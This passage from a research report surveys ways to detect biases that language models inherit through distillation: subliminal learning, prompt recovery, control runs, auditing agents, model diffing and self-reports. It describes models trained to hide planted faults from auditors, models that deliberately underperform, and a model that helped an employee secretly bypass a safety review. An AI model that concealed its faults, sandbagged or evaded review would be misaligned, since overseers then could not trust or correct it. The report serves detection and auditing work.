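### An unreliable effect

Subliminal learning often fails to appear. Africa and Mani tried to include it as a fifth fault in their study of consistency training but dropped it because they couldn't induce it reliably across models and datasets. Results also vary widely between runs of the same experiment. In Liu and colleagues' main experiment with Llama, students preferred owls 17.8 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points.

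*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can represent. With a teacher that preferred wolves, Qwen's own preference for wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but only to 10.3 percent at rank 512. Training all the weights produced no transfer. Removing the default system prompt that the student had seen during training lowered the rank 32 result to 12.9 percent.

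"Artifact" is probably too strong a word, because Tang and colleagues found transfer without LoRA, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. Blank and colleagues found none when they trained all the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A developer who trains all the weights of a large model may therefore face less risk, but many projects use LoRA.

It is also unclear how far results about a preference for owls apply to subtler faults. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the student of an owl-loving teacher may acquire only the concept of owls and not the love of them. Blank and colleagues mention some evidence of a real preference, since a student of a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its least favorite animal. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim that their results show how much hidden transfer occurs in commercial training,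 where datasets are larger and more varied.

Training data can carry a trait even when the student trained on them doesn't show it. Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher's trait from numbers that had not changed the student's behavior, using text optimization, a search for the prompt that best explains a dataset. When they changed how the student trained, for instance by updating only the part of the model that turns tokens into activations, the trait appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. A developer who reuses an apparently harmless set of self-targets with a different training method therefore needs to test the new student too.

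## How an inherited bias could be detected

A developer can look for an inherited fault before and after training the student, and can also run extra training for comparison. Some of the best tests need the original model, the target prompt or the self-targets, so a developer has to keep all three.

### Scoring the targets before training

A developer can estimate the fault rate that the student will copy by checking a random sample of the self-targets against something other than the model, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or people who write their own answers before seeing the model's. If 24 of 200 sampled answers are slanted, the rate among all the targets is probably between 8 and 17 percent. The check is much less useful if the model scores its own targets, because it may fail to detect the mistakes it made when generating them.

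If the method picks the best of several answers, the developer can also plot the share of faulty answers against the score used for picking. Africa and Mani propose this as a test to run before training, because a rising curve predicts that selection will make the fault more common. The plot needs a lot of data. If 20 percent of answers are faulty at every score and the developer sorts 1,000 answers by score into ten equal groups, the highest and lowest fault rates will typically differ by about 12 percentage points by chance alone. With 10,000 answers, the typical gap is about 4 points.

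Africa and Mani's experiments showed that a flat curve doesn't mean the training is safe. They also advise developers to reduce stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and to test again afterward, especially if the model size has changed.

Scoring also misses faults on topics that the sample doesn't cover, and traits that pass through harmless-looking text.

### Putting a hidden trait into words

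In September 2026, Hu and colleagues released SALVE, a method that can sometimes name such a trait before anyone trains a student. It searches for the system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the targets. A candidate prompt $s$ gets the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid s, x)\big].$$

If the teacher wrote the targets under a prompt $s^*$, this loss equals a constant plus the average divergence $D(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s^*, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s, x))$. No prompt can therefore do better than $s^*$, at least with unlimited and unfiltered data. Since nobody can try every possible text, SALVE looks for a good approximation:

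1. Gradient descent finds 128 vectors that, in place of a system prompt, make the targets as likely as possible.
2. The researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into sentences.
3. A search builds up a prompt one sentence at a time, always keeping the four versions with the lowest loss.

In 20 runs on lists of numbers from teacher models that favored a particular animal, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal 18 times. An earlier method that also puts learned vectors into words did so 17 times. Seven variants of other prompt-search methods never named the animal, although several found gibberish strings that lowered the loss considerably.

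SALVE also worked on ordinary preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 pairs that better matched a model's behavior when it was prompted to be sycophantic, and another 25,000 for a prompt to be evil. They gave the recovered prompts to a second model, which predicted how training would change a student model. For almost every student, at least one of three runs led to mostly correct predictions. On randomly chosen pairs, the predictions almost never matched either trait, so the method doesn't seem to find sycophancy everywhere. The recovered prompts do contain invented details, such as unrelated remarks about carbs in one of the sycophantic prompts.

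The formula also shows that SALVE would miss some biases. The earlier prompt asks for respect but makes a model dismissive of a religious minority. The developer's own prompt best explains the resulting targets, so SALVE would at best return a request for respect, with no mention of the minority. If the model wrote the targets without any prompt, the best explanation is an empty prompt, however biased the model is. The method is more promising for a dataset of unknown origin, or for one that a filter has changed, where it might reveal what the filter favored. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a hidden effect, so SALVE's success rate on ordinary self-targets is unknown.

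### Control runs

If a fault becomes more common after training, the target context may not be the cause, because any further training can change a model. A developer can separate the causes by repeating the training with different targets. The invented rates below show how often each model dismisses questions about the minority.

| Training | Dismissive answers |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| On the model's plain answers | 11% |
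| On its answers under an unrelated prompt of the same length | 11% |
| On its answers under the real prompt | 15% |
| On another base model's answers under the real prompt | 14% |

Here, training the model on its own answers accounts for about 1 point of the increase, and the prompt's content for about 4. The unrelated prompt adds nothing, so merely having a prompt isn't the cause. Africa and Mani's plain self-training control matches the second row, and Ichihara and colleagues' unrelated worked solutions served a similar purpose to the third.

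The last row helps show how the slant reaches the student. Hidden traits seldom pass between different base models, so a rate of 14 percent would suggest that most of the slant is in the visible text, where a better filter could catch it. A rate of 11 percent would be harder to interpret, because the slant might depend on shared weights or the other model might react differently to the prompt. The developer can find out which by scoring the other model's answers.

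The comparison works only if the runs use the same questions, amount of text, sampling settings and training settings. Each run should also be repeated with several random seeds, because a fault's rate can differ by many percentage points between runs of the same method. Even perfect controls would not identify a fault that was present before training. If every model in the table were dismissive 10 percent of the time, the controls would show only that training had not changed the rate.

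### Testing the finished student

Besides agreement, the developer needs to measure accuracy on questions with outside answers, both before and after training.

To detect laundering, the developer has to test the warning sign as well as accuracy. One way is to collect answers known to be wrong and count how many a reviewer's usual check would flag before and after training. In the earlier example of 200 wrong answers, 150 changed when the user suggested a different option, so a check for changing answers would have caught 75 percent of the errors before training and none afterwards. The same comparison works for expressions of doubt. If a third of the wrong answers contained a "maybe" before training and a tenth do afterwards, readers get fewer warnings of errors even if accuracy hasn't changed.

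The developer should also test the student with the original prompt restored, paraphrased and negated, since any of these can bring back a fault that is absent without a prompt, and should run the same tests on the untrained model for comparison. Average scores can hide changes on individual problems. After distillation on mathematics, one of the models that Wang and colleagues studied scored 61.7 percent without the prompt and 61.6 percent with it. But with the prompt, it failed 15.9 percent of the problems it had solved without it, and solved a similar number that it had failed. Some of these changes are sampling noise.

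Wang and colleagues also give a bound that covers behaviors nobody thought to test. For any behavior $A$, let $\pi(A \mid x)$ be the probability that the model shows it on question $x$. Then the change in its rate when the prompt $c$ returns satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big|\pi_\theta(A \mid x, c) - \pi_\theta(A \mid x)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)}.$$

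If the average divergence is 0.02 nats, restoring the prompt can't change the average rate of any behavior on those questions by more than 10 percentage points. The bound quickly becomes useless for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A 500-token answer with 0.002 nats per token has a total divergence of 1 nat, which gives a limit of 71 percentage points.

To find side effects, the developer has to ask the model about groups and topics that the prompt doesn't mention. A simple method is to write one question and vary the religion, nationality or political party in it. If the answers differ in tone, length or readiness to help, the developer can ask the original model the same questions to see whether the difference is new.

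### Sending an agent to look for faults

All these tests require the developer to guess what might be wrong. An auditing agent, a language model that questions another model and reports anything suspicious, can search more widely. Its scenarios should not resemble the training data, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near copies of a test can raise a model's score on that test without improving its behavior elsewhere.

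*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents succeed. The researchers planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, including agreement with mistaken users, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each fault in two ways and trained the model not to admit it in two ways, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the fault.

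| Tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a vector that steers the model toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a helper that writes many openings for the model to continue as its answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
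| Conversation and a helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

Some tools made the agent worse because it relied on them too much. When it could read Petri's reports, for example, it questioned the model only about a third as often. But the reports made it much better at detecting sycophancy, the habit of deferring to users, which it identified in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 of 64 without. A developer who worries about several kinds of fault therefore needs more than one tool.

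How easily a fault could be detected depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Some models learned the fault from documents that described it, while others learned it from conversations that Claude wrote under a prompt describing the fault, with that prompt left out of the training data. The second method is context distillation from another model, and it made faults harder to detect. When these models also had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was only 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents, the average was 51.3 percent. A bias that a developer inherits by accident should be somewhat easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to deny it.

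Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so stronger agents may do better. But one correct guess in ten counts as a success, and the score doesn't penalize false alarms, which matter in practice. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors examined two models that deliberately underperformed and three that didn't, and classified only one of the five correctly.

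### Comparing the model before and after

A developer who has kept the original model can compare it with the student directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes *model diffing* as looking for differences between two models in their internal features or circuits.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two ways to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. One compares the weights, finds the directions in which training changed each layer most, and flags inputs whose activations align unusually well with those directions. The other runs both models on unrelated text, averages the difference between their activations over the first few tokens, and has an agent interpret the result. Their published success rates aren't comparable, because the weight method's rate is based on counting inputs that contain a planted trigger, while the activation method's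 rate is based on grading an agent's description of the whole model.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which introduced the activation method, cites research in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has. If so, the change may be too small to appear in the words the model writes, but it may still show in its probabilities. Kocher and colleagues therefore compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a token $a$ after text $c$, the change is

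$$\Delta_a(c) = z_\theta(a \mid c) - z_{\theta_0}(a \mid c),$$

where $z$ is the logit. A typical run uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on the lists. The text doesn't have to be about the fault, because a model trained on cake recipes tends to favor "cake" slightly even where it makes no sense.

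The researchers tested this on a model with 52 planted beliefs about what earns high scores from the reward models used in training, such as including chocolate in recipes. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. Words near the top of the ranking, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", matched at least a third of the 52 beliefs. When the text was in Spanish, color words appeared, matching a belief that applied only to Spanish answers. The choice of text therefore limits what the method can find.

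Kocher and colleagues' method also kept working when they diluted the training data with up to two parts of ordinary text for each part about the planted subject. Dilution is one of the activation method's weak points. At every ratio, their method found more relevant words and helped an agent describe the training more accurately.

Matching the words the method reveals to a known list of biases is easier than identifying unknown biases from the words alone. An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out what the model does with it, and most of the words may not point to a bias. If the model is biased against a minority, the method might reveal the group's name, and the developer would then know to test how the model treats that group.

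Some apparent differences also come from the comparison tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a simulation of a tool that breaks the activations of two models into shared and separate features. A misleading difference appeared when the tool had 1,024 slots for 700 features, and disappeared when it had 4,096 slots for 450. Even a real difference may reflect the new text rather than the new weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes one remedy, which is to examine both models on both the old and new data and keep only features that appear when the trained model processes the new data.

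None of these comparisons can find a fault that survives training unchanged, since it is the same in both models.

### Tracing a fault to its training examples

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes repeating the distillation with part of the data left out and checking whether a behavior changes. This is practical because distilling a model usually takes much less compute than originally training it. If only one of 16 batches of targets causes a fault, the developer can find that batch in four runs by training on half of the remaining candidates each time.

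*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites work by Minegishi and colleagues that comes close to testing this idea. Broad misbehavior after fine-tuning was lower when they removed selected training examples than when they removed the same number at random. Their selection worked about as well as filtering with a language model. The evidence is modest because the evaluation used only eight test questions.

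Many inherited biases are spread across the training targets. If a prompt slightly biases every answer, leaving out any one sixteenth of the targets will hardly change the student. Tracing works better when the bias comes from a cluster of bad examples that a filter missed.

### Testing explanations by changing the input

Once a developer has found a suspicious behavior, they need to explain it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by altering the prompt and checking whether the behavior changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" didn't set the maximum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

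The researchers automated this process with a language model that searches through answers for odd behavior, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, at a cost of $1 to $2. The method also works on unplanned faults, including side effects of harmless instructions. For example, one model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because of an instruction in its system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

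A developer should run experiments like this on the teacher before context distillation, while the prompt is still there to edit.

The same experiments cast doubt on tools that read a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. Three of these tools had helped auditors find planted faults, but none made the agent's predictions more accurate. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools' output usually included both the prompt feature and the behavior, but hardly ever a causal link between them. One tool's output included the link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

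Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted fault tends to show up inside the model as a subject unrelated to the conversation, while the cause of a natural fault is usually something in the prompt. A detection tool's high success rate on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that it can find biases a model picked up by itself. But a side effect that distillation has moved into the weights resembles a planted fault, because its cause is no longer in the prompt. Detection tools might work better on such side effects than on natural faults, though nobody has tested this.

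### What a model can report about itself

A developer could also ask the model about its biases. Many of the models in AuditBench described their planted faults when asked, until they were trained not to, so asking is worth the small effort. But even without such training, a model may describe itself wrongly, because it learns to answer questions about itself separately from how it learns to behave.

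Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model to make the two agree. In one conversation, the model gives an explanation $e$ of how it handles a certain kind of request. In another, it gives an answer $y$ to one such request, without seeing the explanation. A judge gives the pair a score $\phi(e, y)$ for how well they fit, and reinforcement learning minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{e,\,y}\big[\phi(e, y)\big].$$

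Suppose a model's explanation of its behavior is that it never writes discriminatory text, but it writes some when asked. The developer can use training to change either the explanation or the behavior. Correcting only the explanation makes the fault easier to find but doesn't remove it. Training the behavior to match the explanation can remove the fault, but if the explanation states a bad rule, the model may follow that rule more closely.

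To test the explanations, another model wrote requests that Llama-3.1-8B should refuse according to its own description. Before training, Llama refused only 36 percent of them. After training that updated only the explanations, it refused 92 percent of the requests it should refuse under its new description. Updating only the behavior cut successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15 to 0.5 percent, but raised refusals of harmless everyday requests from 1 to 10 percent. After this training, a model that tried to predict Llama's answers was less accurate with Llama's explanations than without them.

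In a more controlled experiment, Pres and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to report a literal bias. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 unfair coins, each with its own chance of heads. The model could produce realistic flips for a coin without being able to state the odds. They then rewarded it for stating odds that matched its own flips, without ever telling it the true odds of the coins used in this step. On ten coins left out of the reward training, its stated odds came to explain 64 percent of the variation in its actual flips, up from 24 percent.

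This kind of training is also a form of consistency training and shares some of its weaknesses. Early versions converged on vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any answer. Llama also judged its own consistency, so it could wrongly rate an answer as respectful and count it as consistent with a stated rule to be respectful. The explanations cover only behavior that appears during training. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly all the training requests, so it learned little about when it would refuse. Pres and colleagues expect the method to miss rare behaviors.

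Models may also have no special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. When trained on data about the other model, each predicted that model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own. A self-report can still point to a fault worth testing, but an outside model trained on the same data may do just as well.

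### How many cases an audit needs

Many audits are too small to find the bias they are looking for. Take a company that has distilled a prompt about respect into its chatbot. It knows that the original model dismissed 10 percent of questions about a religious minority and wants to notice if the rate has risen to 15 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, each model has to answer

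$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

questions. For 10 and 15 percent, this is about 690. With only 100 questions per model, the audit would detect the rise about one time in five.

Suppose the company runs the full test and finds 69 dismissive answers from the original model and 104 from the student. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.005$), and the true rise is probably between 1.6 and 8.6 percentage points. The company would next test a control model trained with an unrelated prompt. If the control's true rate of dismissive answers is 11 percent, telling it apart from the student takes about 1,100 questions per model, because the gap between them is smaller than the gap between the student and the original.

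Other details of the audit can change the number a good deal:

- **Rare faults.** A rise from 1 to 1.5 percent takes about 7,700 questions per model, though the fault has become half again as common in both cases.
- **Many groups.** With 20 groups and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. A stricter threshold fixes this but requires about 1,300 questions per group.
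- **Imperfect judges.** If the judge misses a fifth of the dismissive answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, the audit needs about 1,400 questions.
- **Shared questions.** Giving both models the same questions can save a lot of work. If the student newly dismisses 7 percent of them and stops dismissing 2 percent, about 280 are enough.
- **Repeated samples.** Ten answers to each of 69 questions are worth much less than 690 separate questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as about 125.

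Even a large audit of one student describes only that student. To learn whether the method tends to cause the bias, the company would have to train and test several students.

The table shows which tests can detect each kind of inherited fault.

| Test | A fault survives | A side effect becomes the default | A fault grows | The sign of a fault disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring targets against outside answers | Yes, on the topics scored | Yes, if the text shows it | Only if selection causes it | No |
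| Searching for a prompt that explains the targets | No | Finds the prompt, not the side effect | Possibly, if selection causes it | Can recover a lost prompt |
| Control runs | No | Yes | Yes | Only if each run includes a test of the sign |
| Accuracy before and after | Yes | Yes, on the topics tested | Yes | No |
| Share of known errors that reviewers flag | No | No | No | Yes |
| Original prompt restored, paraphrased or negated | Only if it depends on the prompt | Only if it depends on the prompt | Only if it depends on the prompt | Finds faults that a test without the prompt misses |
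| Comparing groups and topics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditing agents | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Comparing logits or activations before and after | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Possibly, if the sign is a choice of words |
| Training again without some examples | No | Only if few examples cause it | Only if few examples cause it | Only if few examples cause it |
| Asking the model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
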